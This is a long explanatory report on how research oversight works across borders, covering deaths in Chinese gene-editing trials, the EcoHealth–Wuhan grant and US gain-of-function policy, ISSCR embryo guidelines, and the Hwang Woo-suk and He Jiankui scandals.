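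### What the sponsors disclosed and what the authorities did

HuidaGene Therapeutics, a Shanghai company, sponsored the other gene-editing trial, in boys aged four to eight with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The fourth and last patient died in August 2025 after a high dose. The company announced the death on 5 August 2026, after a months-long STAT News investigation. According to The Straits Times' *Child dies in Chinese gene-editing trial* (2026), HuidaGene said the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies had received a report on time, "in accordance with good clinical practice". It also said it had submitted its analysis to a journal in January. SCGE's *An Open-label, Multidose Dose-escalation Study*, a copy of the public trial record, lists four participants and no results.

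If HuidaGene's account is right, a company can follow the reporting rules and still keep a child's death from the public for a year. US law would not have forced it to publish either, because sponsors don't have to post results from Phase 1 trials. But a US sponsor must tell the FDA within seven days about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused, and the FDA can then halt other trials of similar treatments. If a report stays within one hospital, doctors elsewhere can't use it to protect their patients. The boy died about four months after the girl, and both had received a type of virus called AAV. Doctors already knew that high doses of AAV could kill, so news of her death might not have saved him, but his doctors and parents should have had the chance to consider it.

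Qiu's team had submitted its animal research to *Nature* in December 2024. The paper, published in February 2026, did not mention the girl's death or her family's money. *Nature*'s deputy editor told Retraction Watch (2026) that the journal had never heard of a planned trial in people. The journal added a warning note to the paper on 29 July.

The authorities knew about the girl's death long before the public did. The hospital's ethics committee met two days after she died, blamed the treatment and ended the study. The hospital later paid a modest fine to a local health authority, but Qiu faced no public penalty, according to *Science*'s account in CBS News' *6-year-old girl dies in gene-editing trial, leading to scientist's firing*. Harsher penalties came only after foreign journalists published the story. Less than four months later, Shanghai announced that Qiu and the paper's first author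 had lost their jobs and were barred from government science projects for five years. It also demoted the head of the trial and disciplined the chairman of the ethics committee. Inspectors found no fabricated data, but the methods in the paper did not match what the team had done.

Patients have also died in Western companies' trials of new cell therapies. Steenhuysen (2026), in *CAR-T trial deaths do not deter lupus patients hoping for a cure*, reported in November that trials by Novartis and Bristol Myers Squibb were on hold after four deaths among patients with autoimmune diseases. The companies had not released full details. The deaths in China are therefore weak evidence that its trials are more dangerous, especially since nobody publishes a reliable count of investigator-initiated trials or their participants, but they are better evidence of slow disclosure.

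### Scandal, foreign buyers and national ambition

China's State Council issued a stricter rule, Order No. 818, in September 2025, before either child's death became public. It took effect on 1 May 2026. Hospitals must now file trials of new biomedical technologies with the national health authority soon after their own committees approve them, and the authority can stop a trial it considers unsafe. Officials had published a first draft in February 2019, three months after the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of gene-edited babies. The rule took more than six years to finish, and both children entered trials during that time. It still relies on the hospital's review before a trial begins, so it might not have stopped a committee that was willing to approve the girl's treatment without the monkey data, but the national authority would at least have received the file.

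Scandals prompted the strongest protections for participants, but slowly. Nigeria adopted a national code 11 years after the Trovan trial, and India adopted a compensation rule eight years after opening to foreign trials. These reforms also depended on people and institutions the sponsors did not control, including journalists, a health rights group and India's Supreme Court. In the girl's case, the hospital and a local authority had known of her death for more than a year without making it public.

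Foreign buyers had a more mixed effect. They gave China a reason to join the ICH and India a reason to write GCP into its rules, because data that met neither standard would be hard to sell. They care much less about participants' rights that do not affect the data. When India made sponsors pay for more kinds of harm, companies lobbied for relief and some moved their trials elsewhere. In response, the government relaxed the most expensive requirements but kept the rest, which is some evidence against a race to the bottom.

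The best explanation for China's audit is that the government wanted a drug industry that could sell abroad, and bad data was an obstacle. No single scandal forced the audit. The same ambition kept the lighter route for investigator-initiated trials in place, because that route gave Chinese companies results in people sooner than their rivals. Ambition improves the standards that help a product succeed, and honest records help far more reliably than careful consent talks with frightened parents.

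These three countries are not a fair sample, because each is well known partly for its scandals. A country where trials arrived and nothing came to light would leave little record, whether its hospitals were careful or nobody looked. The speed of reform is also weak evidence of how well trials are reviewed in practice. Nigeria's committees, India's registered committees and China's hospital boards all now have written duties, but nobody has measured across the three countries how often they reject bad trials.

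## Grant conditions and gain-of-function research overseas

A hospital committee in Kano or Shanghai answers to its own government, but a foreign funder can add rules. NIH attaches conditions to the research it funds abroad, including work a foreign laboratory does under a subaward from an American grant. A laboratory that breaks these conditions can lose the money, much as a trial site that refuses FDA inspectors can make its data unusable. The conditions matter especially in pathogen research, because an accident abroad could start an outbreak that spreads to the funder's country.

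The best-documented test of such conditions is an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit that passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH required EcoHealth to report worrying results, but it received the relevant report almost two years late and never saw the laboratory records behind it.

### The same work at different safety levels

Laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels, from level 1 for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults to level 4 for the most dangerous. Each level adds stricter practices, equipment and building controls to those of the level below.

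Countries assign the same work to different biosafety levels. In 2012, for example, Canada required level 4 for new strains of H5N1 bird flu that laboratories in Wisconsin and Rotterdam had studied at an upgraded level 3. Shi Zhengli, who led the Wuhan institute's coronavirus group, said in 2020 that her team did some of its work on bat coronaviruses at level 2, while leading American groups used level 3 for similar viruses. A level is also only a minimum standard, and two level 3 laboratories can differ a good deal in how carefully people work.

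American rules only partly close these gaps. The main US biosafety manual is guidance, while NIH's guidelines on genetic engineering have more force because they are a condition of its awards (NIH, 2026). But for projects abroad, they largely defer to the host country's rules where it has any. In August 2026 NIH proposed replacing the guidelines with a policy that would also cover natural pathogens that cause human disease. Each institution would have to promise in writing to comply, and NIH would have to approve that promise every four years.

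### From a voluntary halt to federal review

In late 2011 two NIH-funded teams prepared to publish studies of H5N1 strains that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka led one team at the University of Wisconsin, and Ron Fouchier led the other at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam. In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Kawaoka and Fouchier, announced a 60-day halt to such work so that governments could discuss it.

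The halt lasted a year. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they asked laboratories in the United States, and US-funded laboratories abroad, to wait until the US government had set its conditions. A Dutch laboratory with European funding was free to restart sooner.

The Dutch government had meanwhile tried export control. It told Fouchier that his manuscript contained sensitive technology and that he needed a licence to send it to the American journal *Science*. He first said he would publish without one, then applied under protest and received it in April 2012. The licence covered only the manuscript's export and did not make the laboratory safer. Erasmus challenged the licence requirement and lost in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside on procedural grounds two years later, leaving open whether export rules cover scientific papers.

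In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) traces the decision to the H5N1 dispute and unrelated accidents in government laboratories. NIH's infectious disease institute, NIAID, sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects it thought the pause covered. The government asked scientists not to continue the work with other money, but they were free to do so, as they had been under the 2001 limit on stem cell funding.

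The pause ended in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which oversees NIH, introduced a review framework. An HHS panel would weigh the risks and benefits of projects that staff could reasonably expect to create, transfer or use a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential. But the panel reviewed only the projects that the funding agency sent it. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the panel reviewed a handful of experiments and let almost all of them proceed unchanged.

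In 2024 the Biden administration published a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. It was meant to clarify which experiments needed HHS review, but it still left funding agencies to decide which ones qualified.

### Did the paused work move abroad?

Nobody appears to have counted how many paused projects continued in another country, and there is very little evidence on whether any did. The 18 letters covered too few projects for the kind of publication count that Vakili and colleagues used for stem cells. NIH later exempted about half of the affected projects, so fewer had any reason to move.

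In the two best-known cases, the researchers don't appear to have moved to avoid grant conditions. HHS approved new funding for both Kawaoka's and Fouchier's flu research after the 2017 framework, and each man still ran his laboratory where he had before, which in Fouchier's case was already abroad. But both were prominent scientists with secure posts, and a junior researcher whose grant stopped might have taken a job overseas or left the field without anyone noticing.

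NIH made the EcoHealth award, which funded the Wuhan subaward, on 27 May 2014, almost five months before the White House announced the pause. The dates are evidence against the claim, sometimes made by critics, that the work went abroad to escape the pause. Critics have better grounds to complain that the project continued in Wuhan while the pause was in force.

The lack of recorded moves is only weak evidence that restricted research has not moved abroad. As in stem cell research, a foreign partner can do the restricted part, and if local money pays for it, an American funder may never learn of it.

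### The conditions on the EcoHealth grant

NIH awarded EcoHealth about $3.7 million between 2014 and 2020 to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. Roughly $600,000 went to the Wuhan institute. NIH had no direct contract with the institute, because federal rules make the main recipient responsible for supervising its subrecipients.

The main account is the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023). In May 2016 NIAID staff read EcoHealth's annual report and warned that the work might fall under the pause. EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to produce anything dangerous, and offered to stop and inform NIAID if any of the viruses it studied grew much better than expected. NIAID accepted this, decided that the pause did not apply, and wrote the safeguard into the award.

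The grant condition for the fifth year, which began in June 2018, set the threshold at growth more than ten times that of the natural strain. EcoHealth had to notify NIAID immediately if a virus passed it, and further work might then need HHS review. NIAID never defined "immediately". EcoHealth had largely proposed this safeguard itself, and NIAID depended on EcoHealth to report when a virus triggered it.

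### A late report and missing notebooks

EcoHealth's report on the fifth year was due at the end of September 2019. EcoHealth started it in NIH's online system that July but did not submit it until 3 August 2021. NIH's own rules required staff to ask for a missing report within 30 days, yet the auditors found no sign that anyone did so until Lauer (2021), who oversaw NIH's outside grants, wrote to EcoHealth in July 2021.

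EcoHealth said it was locked out of the system because NIH had renewed the grant for five more years. The auditors found no messages reporting such a problem. If EcoHealth's account is right, it also reflects badly on NIH, which had renewed the grant without the final results from the earlier one.

NIH staff concluded from the late report that one virus in Wuhan had passed the growth threshold and that EcoHealth should have notified them immediately. EcoHealth disagreed, saying that the result came from an experiment it had already described in its 2018 report and that NIH had misread the data. The auditors did not judge the science, but they agreed with NIH that including a result in an annual report is not immediate notification.

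The original records might have settled whether the two reports described one experiment. On 5 November 2021 NIH asked EcoHealth for dated copies of the laboratory notebooks and electronic files from the Wuhan institute. EcoHealth passed the request to the institute, which did not supply them. EcoHealth's contract gave it the right to examine the institute's records, and federal rules required EcoHealth to secure the same access for NIH.

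By then neither NIH nor EcoHealth had much influence over the institute. NIH had ordered EcoHealth to stop paying the institute more than 18 months earlier, as EcoHealth pointed out in its defence. The institute had been much more open before the pandemic. EcoHealth staff met its scientists in person at least 20 times between June 2014 and December 2019, and travelled to Wuhan every year. The money stopped only a few months after the outbreak began, so it is hard to separate the effects of losing the grant from the effects of the Chinese government's secrecy about COVID-19. The auditors gave more weight to China's lack of cooperation.

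EcoHealth also failed to list its subawards on a public database for at least five years, and all 11 of the contracts that the auditors checked lacked at least one element required by federal rules. NIH found that the agreements did not clearly state when reports were due or what they had to cover. The auditors identified $89,171 in improper spending, including a $5 alcoholic drink on a 2015 hotel bill. They could trace spending in this detail because the receipts were in New York, but the scientific records were in Wuhan.

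### Was it gain-of-function research?

NIH reviewed the grant in 2016 under the pause and in 2018 under the HHS framework, and both times decided the restrictions did not apply. Critics argue that the pause should have covered the work and that the HHS panel should later have reviewed it. Defenders reply that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the altered versions gained no new ability to do so.

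Part of the dispute is over the definition of gain-of-function research, which in its broad sense includes much routine work. Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told a House subcommittee in May 2024 that the agency had funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan in this broad sense, but not the kind that federal policy restricted.

The other part is about judgement, because both the pause and the framework depended on what people could reasonably expect beforehand. An unexpected result did not put a project in breach, so prompt reporting was essential: reviewers could learn of a surprise only from a report. NIAID also instructed its staff to "err on the side of inclusion" when referring proposals for closer review. It was concerned enough to write a special condition into the grant but never sent the project to the HHS panel. The critics therefore have a good case that the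 project deserved an outside review, whatever the panel would have decided.

This dispute does not establish where COVID-19 came from. NIH does not believe that either of the reported experiments was connected to the pandemic virus. In a 2024 House inquiry, the Republican majority concluded that a research accident was likely, while the Democratic minority found that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained plausible.

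### How the funding ended

On 19 April 2020 NIH told EcoHealth to stop paying the Wuhan institute, and five days later it cancelled the whole grant "for convenience". Federal rules do not allow NIH to cancel a grant for that reason, and NIH did not mention EcoHealth's right to appeal in its letter. EcoHealth appealed anyway. In July NIH restored the grant but suspended it in the same letter, demanding answers about biosafety in Wuhan and a visit by outside inspectors.

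Meanwhile, NIH gave EcoHealth two new awards worth about $4.2 million for research in Southeast Asia and Bangladesh. In January 2022 it added stricter conditions to them, citing EcoHealth's history of noncompliance. A grantee watching this could reasonably have concluded that a missing report would have few consequences unless it became a political issue.

NIH permanently ended the Wuhan Institute of Virology's subaward in August 2022 and restarted the rest of the project without the institute in 2023. HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years in September 2023, although it was no longer receiving any from this grant. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and in January 2025 barred it and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. Losing federal funding hurt EcoHealth far more than the institute, because EcoHealth depended mainly on government grants and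 contracts, while the institute had the support of the Chinese state.

### New rules for foreign partners

In May 2025 NIH stopped making awards that included new foreign subawards. It replaced them with separate awards to the foreign partners, each linked to the American award. This lets NIH see where the money goes and demand records directly from the partner, which it could not do in Wuhan.

But a direct award does not guarantee that NIH will get the paperwork. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health Did Not Receive 81 of 109 Required* found that NIH was missing three quarters of the required audit reports for foreign grant recipients. In fiscal 2022, 224 such recipients received about $257 million in total. The new system therefore depends on NIH following up on late reports, which it failed to do even with an American grantee.

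On 5 May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order ending federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern, such as China, and in other countries without adequate oversight. The order suspended such work elsewhere until a new policy was ready, and gave the White House science office 120 days to write one to replace the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), it was unclear whether the older rules still applied in the meantime.

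In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects. Britschgi reports that even some critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi but almost no virus research. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the riskiest projects. If Ebright was right, staff could still avoid applying the rules to a project by the way they classified it.

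The new policy came more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research everywhere, and requires outside review of projects that might turn into it. It also creates a category called "international research of concern", with two parts:

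- Life sciences research in a country of concern, or outside the United States by an institution or person of concern, can receive no federal money. This applies to all life sciences, so it covers a harmless study of crop genetics as well as work on viruses.
- Research elsewhere that could reasonably pose a threat, in a country with inadequate oversight, can receive money only after the funding agency has assessed the risk and whether the institution can supervise the work.

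The policy relies on written statements from people in the United States, whom the government can punish.

| Who | What they must certify or check |
|---|---|
| Lead scientist | Whether the project is, or might become, dangerous gain-of-function research; the names of key staff, foreign partners and any work abroad |
| Research institution | That it has checked each proposal for both categories of risk and that the scientist's answer is correct |
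| The institution's designated contact | That the application is accurate and truthful |
| Funding agency | The scientists' answers, the names, and whether a foreign laboratory meets US safety standards |

If a project unexpectedly becomes dangerous, the scientist must stop work and tell the funder within 24 hours. This deadline is clearer than the "immediately" in the EcoHealth award, which the Inspector General had told NIH to define. Scientists and institutions that break the rules, including by failing to recognise and report such a change, can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The government may also treat a scientist's violation as the employer's.

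Recipients must also accept that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. That wording makes it easier to sue over a false certification under the False Claims Act, which allows triple damages and lets whistleblowers bring cases and share the proceeds. This incentive might lead laboratory workers to disclose more than an annual report contains.

A single review body will advise on risky proposals and may audit up to a quarter of the projects that scientists declare safe each year. The policy describes the body as independent, but the funding agencies set it up and make the final decision on each grant. It is still a stronger check than the 2017 panel, which could review only projects referred to it. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold until the agency issues its own detailed guidance, which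 was due in November.

### What the United States gains and loses by withdrawing

The case for withdrawing is that a government should not pay for dangerous work it cannot check. In Wuhan, NIH had a special grant condition, a contractual right to the records and a partner that visited every year, but it still could not find out what happened in one experiment. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found broad agreement that the riskiest gain-of-function research can endanger the public, but no agreement on how far it has led directly to vaccines or treatments.

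Many microbiologists think the new policy goes too far. The American Society for Microbiology said it would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, saw the policy as a step towards holding other countries to American standards, but wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training at home. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news digest *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) notes that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. Because the penalties are so heavy, this vagueness may lead careful scientists to avoid permitted work.

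The more serious safety objection is that a funder loses the right to ask questions when it withdraws. NIH learned about the Wuhan experiments because it was paying for some of them. The 2016 annual report prompted its first inquiry, and the late report revealed the disputed result. The American money, roughly $120,000 a year, was a small sum for a major state institute, which could probably have done similar work without it and without sending NIH any reports.

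That right only helps if the funder uses it and the host government allows a response. NIH let almost two years pass without the most important report, and the institute was still cooperating for part of that time, so better supervision might have achieved more than the record suggests. After the outbreak, no wording in a grant could have made the institute hand over its notebooks. For research risky enough to need a special warning condition, the EcoHealth case supports refusing money unless the funder can see the original records while the work is under way.

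It does not support cutting off all life sciences research in a whole country. Low-risk projects keep American scientists in contact with foreign laboratories whose other work they may want to know about. For countries not on the banned list, the policy tests whether a particular institution can supervise its work, which is closer to the FDA's practice of refusing data from a particular site. NIH has applied a similarly broad limit to virus hunting. In October 2026 it revived its research network on emerging diseases but barred members from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers said was at odds with the network's purpose, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026).

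The policy also requires institutions that take federal life sciences money to report their privately funded gain-of-function work of concern every year. Institutions with no federal money are only encouraged to follow the rules, and the Congressional Research Service cites an estimate that a quarter of human pathogen research in the United States takes place in the private sector. GAO has long urged the government to put one body in charge of assessing the risks from all high-containment laboratories, including private ones, but the government had not done so by December 2025. The new policy assigns a working group to consider rules for private research and acknowledges that stopping all of it would require a new law. Until then, an American company can pay a foreign laboratory for work that NIH is not allowed to fund, and the policy does not require the company to tell anyone.

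## What researchers carry with them: training, guidelines and journals

Where neither a grant nor the FDA gives the home government any control over research abroad, researchers might still keep to the standards they learned at home. Embryo research is a good test because the field has detailed professional rules and many scientists work in places without equivalent laws. In the known cases, knowing the rules was not enough to ensure that scientists followed them. They did so most reliably when a journal, employer or colleague had something they wanted and could find out what they were doing.

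### The 14-day limit and the stem cell guidelines

The best-known rule in embryo research is that nobody should grow a human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that age the primitive streak appears, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. A British government committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Britain made it law in 1990. Most countries now prohibit growing embryos past 14 days, according to BioNews' *Event Review*.

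For decades the 14-day rule did not restrict scientists in practice, because nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab that long. In 2016 teams at the University of Cambridge and Rockefeller University in New York came close to the limit, and both ended their experiments by day 14. The Cambridge team would have committed a crime by continuing past it. No US federal law set a limit, and the New York team stopped because of a professional rule.

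The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) put such rules into guidelines in 2006 and revised them in 2016, 2021 and 2025. ISSCR's *Laboratory-based Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research, Embryo Research, and Related Research Activities* (2025) sorts experiments into five groups:

| Category | What scientists must do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Nothing beyond ordinary laboratory review | Routine work with existing stem cell lines |
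| 1B | Report the work to a specialist committee | Human stem cells in animal embryos that stay in the dish |
| 2 | Get the committee's approval first | Deriving new lines from embryos; editing embryos in the laboratory |
| 3A | Refrain for now | Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
| 3B | Refrain altogether | Reproductive cloning; putting a human embryo in an animal's uterus |

The committee should include scientists and ethicists with no part in the project, as well as members of the public from outside the institution.

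Scientists wrote the International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) guidelines for themselves and can relax them. The 2016 version banned growing human embryos past 14 days, but the 2021 version dropped the ban. Johnston, Baylis and Greely (2021), who disagree about embryo research, jointly objected that the society had proposed no limit in its place. The current guidelines call for public discussion and let a committee consider longer culture only where the public broadly supports it and local law permits it. These conditions are a real safeguard, but they replace one worldwide limit with a separate decision in each country. A scientist who wants to go past 14 days now has more reason to look for a country that allows it.

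The 2025 revision changed only the sections on embryo models, which are structures that scientists grow from stem cells to imitate an early embryo (ISSCR, 2025). Every three-dimensional model now needs a committee's approval, and nobody may try to grow one to the point where it could survive. Lewis and Holm (2026) point out in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines* that committees usually review one study at a time, so a laboratory could develop the parts of a model in separate studies, none of which obviously needs approval. This would be even harder to catch if the studies took place in different countries, because no single committee would see them all.

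### How a guideline binds without a law

ISSCR can't inspect laboratories or fine scientists, so it relies on others to apply its guidelines. Funders should require applicants to show that they comply, and universities should keep their staff informed of the rules. Senior authors are responsible for everyone on their projects, including junior researchers. Journal editors may ask to see the study plan and documents showing where embryos and cells came from.

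Employers have the most direct power over researchers. *Self-patterning of human stem cells into post-implantation lineages* reports that a Yale committee approved the work on embryo-like structures under the ISSCR guidelines and Connecticut's policies. A Yale scientist who ignored the committee would risk losing their job.

Journals can apply the same rules in several countries at once. *Human embryo polarization requires PLC signaling to mediate trophectoderm specification* describes experiments at five institutions in Spain, Britain, China and the United States, and its authors declare that all the work met the ISSCR guidelines. For the Spanish part, they report that 95 fertility patients donated 260 embryos without payment and that a national commission gave its approval. These are the authors' own statements, but making a false one would be a serious offence in science.

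Venkatesh, Iltis and Matthews (2023) reviewed the policies of leading biomedical journals and found that only one publisher required a statement about human embryos. Yet every embryo paper they examined included some kind of ethics statement. Researchers were evidently doing more than these journals specifically required, which is some evidence that they keep the habit when they move abroad. The statements varied so widely in content that readers could not easily use them to check compliance.

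A required form also does little if nobody reads it closely. In October 2023, ISSCR's journal, *Stem Cell Reports*, began requiring authors to complete a checklist on how they had tested and described their cells. *Enhancing rigor and reproducibility* reports that many checklists in a small sample were incomplete, and that editors had only scanned them and had not passed them to reviewers. The checklist concerns scientific quality, but an ethics form could easily fail in the same way.

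An author rejected by one journal can also try another. In 2015 Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou became the first scientist to report editing human embryos with CRISPR, a tool for cutting and changing DNA. According to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies* (2018), leading Western journals rejected the paper because it broke ethics rules and contained little science, and an obscure English-language journal in Beijing then published it. Royal Society Te Apārangi, New Zealand's science academy, reported that *Nature* later adopted a stricter policy on such work, which includes consulting an ethicist on especially sensitive papers. But editors see a paper only after the experiment is over, so the threat of rejection protects embryos or patients only if the scientist thinks about it beforehand.

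### Hwang Woo-suk and his American co-author

Hwang Woo-suk's cloning fraud in South Korea began before the ISSCR had any guidelines, but older rules of medical ethics already covered how he obtained eggs. Cloning requires eggs because researchers replace an egg's nucleus with one from another person's cell. In his 2004 and 2005 papers in *Science*, Hwang reported a total of 427 eggs from 34 unpaid volunteers, according to figures in Clay's *Hwang Woo-suk's Use of Human Eggs for Research 2002-2005*. Seoul National University's investigators counted 2,061 eggs from 129 women, according to BioWorld.

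Some egg donors received about $1,400, and others got up to about $2,100 off their fertility treatment. When a woman gave eggs both for her own treatment and for research, the better ones went to Hwang. Some donors needed hospital care for a severe reaction to the procedure. The university found that Hwang had gone to the hospital with one of the two junior researchers who donated, according to Bioethics Today's *Hwang Woo-suk Fabrication*. His team had also given female technicians a form asking them to agree to donate.

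No Korean law prevented the two researchers from donating eggs at the time, and the country banned payments for eggs only in 2005, according to Time's *Why South Koreans Defend a Cloning Scientist*. Hwang nevertheless seems to have known that scientists elsewhere would disapprove, since he hid both practices. He told readers that the donors were unpaid, and when *Nature* reported in May 2004 that a student had given eggs, he denied it.

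Ethics committees at two Korean universities had approved Hwang's work, but Saunders and Savulescu's *Research ethics and lessons from Hwanggate* describes a wider system that was compromised. A co-author of the 2004 paper was president of the research centre that helped to fund the research and sat on the centre's ethics committee, whose own rules prohibited creating embryos for stem cell research. Hwang had also paid for research by another co-author, who became the South Korean president's science adviser.

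Gerald Schatten of the University of Pittsburgh might have provided an independent check. He met Hwang almost every month during 2004 and wrote each draft of the 2005 paper, but he relied on data, tables and figures that Hwang sent him. The University of Pittsburgh's *Summary Investigative Report on Allegations of Possible Scientific Misconduct* (2006) lists warnings he missed. He did not ask why some results differed between two versions of a table. When Hwang told him in January 2005 that some cells had become contaminated, Schatten accepted that this was a minor problem, although replacement lines could not have been ready by 15 March, when the paper was submitted. He also signed a letter stating that all 25 authors had approved the manuscript, though probably only a few had read it.

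Schatten had financial reasons not to look too closely at Hwang's work. Within 15 months he accepted $40,000 in fees from Hwang, including $10,000 in cash, and asked him for another $200,000 to support his own laboratory. Schatten argued that American funding rules had kept him away from the original data, but the investigators consulted people who had advised him and disagreed. The rules barred him from using federal money on the project and from having the cells in Pennsylvania, but he could have examined them under a microscope in Seoul. Although the investigators found that he probably knew nothing of the fraud, they called his neglect "research misbehavior".

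Schatten acted quickly once he had proof that one of Hwang's staff had donated eggs. He learned of it on Friday 11 November 2005 and publicly ended the collaboration on the next working day. Only three days before, Hwang had assured him that it was untrue. Schatten did carry his standards into the Korean collaboration, but they had no effect while Hwang, who was breaking them, was his only source of information.

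Koreans exposed the fraud. Ryu Young-joon, a doctor who had worked in Hwang's laboratory, started the investigation, as he later told *Nature* in an interview summarised by the Center for Genetics and Society. The Los Angeles Times article *South Korean Cloning Scandal Takes Toll on Whistle-Blowers* describes how a former member of the team emailed an investigative programme on the Korean channel MBC in June 2005. In December, anonymous scientists posted evidence online that Hwang had used a duplicate photograph and suspect DNA results. *Science*'s reviewers had missed these problems, but publication let other scientists check the evidence.

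At first, the public turned on the whistle-blowers. MBC took the programme off the air, and ten of its 12 regular advertisers left. Ryu lost his job and spent six months in hiding with his family, according to Pesquisa FAPESP's *Protection for whistle-blowers*. *Science* retracted both papers in January 2006, and a Korean court convicted Hwang in 2009 of embezzlement and breaking bioethics law.

### He Jiankui and the people who knew

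He Jiankui had spent years in American laboratories before he made the first gene-edited babies. From 2007 he studied for a doctorate at Rice University under the biophysicist Michael Deem, then worked at Stanford with Stephen Quake, an expert in DNA sequencing. In 2012 he joined the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen.

He Jiankui could clearly explain the main objection to his experiment. Science's *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (2019) reports that at a small meeting in California in January 2017 he called creating gene-edited people before solving the safety problems "extremely irresponsible". Five weeks later he applied for ethics approval to create them. On 10 June he met the first couples, and the next month he told a conference in New York that a single failure could kill the field, but did not mention his own trial.

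The trial enrolled eight couples in which the man had HIV. He Jiankui edited their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene that HIV uses to infect cells. The children did not need this protection, because the clinic could already remove the virus from the father's sperm. Twin girls were born in October 2018. One had the change in only one of her two copies of the gene, so she would not have been protected from HIV.

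This is a narrow test of American training, because He had studied biophysics and sequencing, which don't prepare anyone to run a trial on people. William Hurlbut, a Stanford bioethicist who tried to talk him out of the experiment, said that universities teach foreign researchers little about the ethics of applying their work. Scholars disagree about how clear the rules were. In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that trials of heritable genome editing "might be permitted" under strict conditions, and He later insisted that he had met them all. The historian Benjamin Hurlbut, William's son, blames the committee for not drawing a clearer line. Its members reply that He ignored their conditions. His earlier remarks in California support them, because he had named unsolved safety problems as a reason to wait and then went ahead without solving them.

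Ryan Ferrell, who handled He's publicity, counted about five dozen outsiders who knew or suspected what He was doing. Several objected to his face:

- Quake advised against the experiment, then urged He to get proper approval. When He reported a pregnancy, Quake replied, "Wow, that's quite an achievement!"
- Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate at the University of Massachusetts, warned He about the risk to the child and asked not to be kept informed. He remained an adviser to He's company, according to Choi and Marchione (2019), in *American Nobel Laureate Knew About Chinese Scientist Gene-Editing Babies*.
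- Matthew Porteus, a children's cancer doctor at Stanford, spent more than half an hour in January 2018 telling He why the plan was wrong. Porteus assumed he had changed He's mind, but He had already tried to start a pregnancy.

Science does not name any scientist who knew of He Jiankui's plans and alerted his university or the Chinese authorities. *Why were scientists silent over gene-edited babies?* (Kofler, 2019) notes that some defended their silence by saying they were unsure of his intentions. They also had no obvious place to report a scientist in another country whose experiment might be legal there.

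Deem was the foreign scientist closest to the trial. He was present when the first couples discussed consent, and he told the Associated Press that participants understood the risks. His lawyers later said he had not met the parents of the edited children or anyone else whose embryos were edited. Williams's *The US Scientists Who Knew About CRISPRed Babies* cites a 2022 STAT report that Deem regularly received data from the trial, which Deem also denies. Rice investigated him, and he left the university. Stanford cleared its three faculty members in April 2019, according to the Associated Press, but did not publish the details. The public therefore can't judge how well either university enforced its rules.

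The trial's ethics approval had seven signatures from a private hospital in Shenzhen. The hospital later said its committee had never met about the trial and the signatures had probably been forged. Starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo was already against China's official guidelines, but the guidelines themselves set no penalty. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally, and found that he had forged ethics documents. China has since made implanting edited embryos a specific crime.

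He Jiankui's training may even have helped him to imitate a proper trial. He had the consent forms, ethics approval and entry in the official Chinese trial registry that a journal would expect. A reporter for *MIT Technology Review* exposed him after finding the registry entry. Wanting to publish did not make him wait, and he apparently believed that a success would win acceptance. A year after the news broke, no journal had published his manuscript. *Why the paper on the CRISPR babies stayed secret for so long* (MIT Technology Review, 2019) describes the dilemma the manuscript posed for editors.

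### Human-monkey embryos in Kunming

A team led by Juan Carlos Izpisua Belmonte of the Salk Institute in California brought more review to its work in China. In April 2021 the team reported in *Cell* that it had put human stem cells into monkey embryos, partly to learn how scientists might one day grow human organs in animals. Most of the authors worked at Kunming University of Science and Technology. The team injected 25 human cells into each embryo six days after creating it, and 103 of the embryos were still developing ten days later, according to Drug Target Review's *Scientists generate human-monkey chimeric embryos*. Some lived for up to 20 days, and all of them stayed in the dish.

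The Kunming group had a new method for keeping monkey embryos alive outside the body, which the Salk team needed. American funding rules also gave the team a reason to go abroad. NIH's 2009 stem cell guidelines bar federal funding for putting human stem cells of this kind into early monkey embryos, though no US law forbids the experiment. The Spanish newspaper *El País*, which first revealed the work in 2019, reported that the team had chosen China to avoid legal problems. Both the method and the rules may have mattered, but nothing published shows which mattered more.

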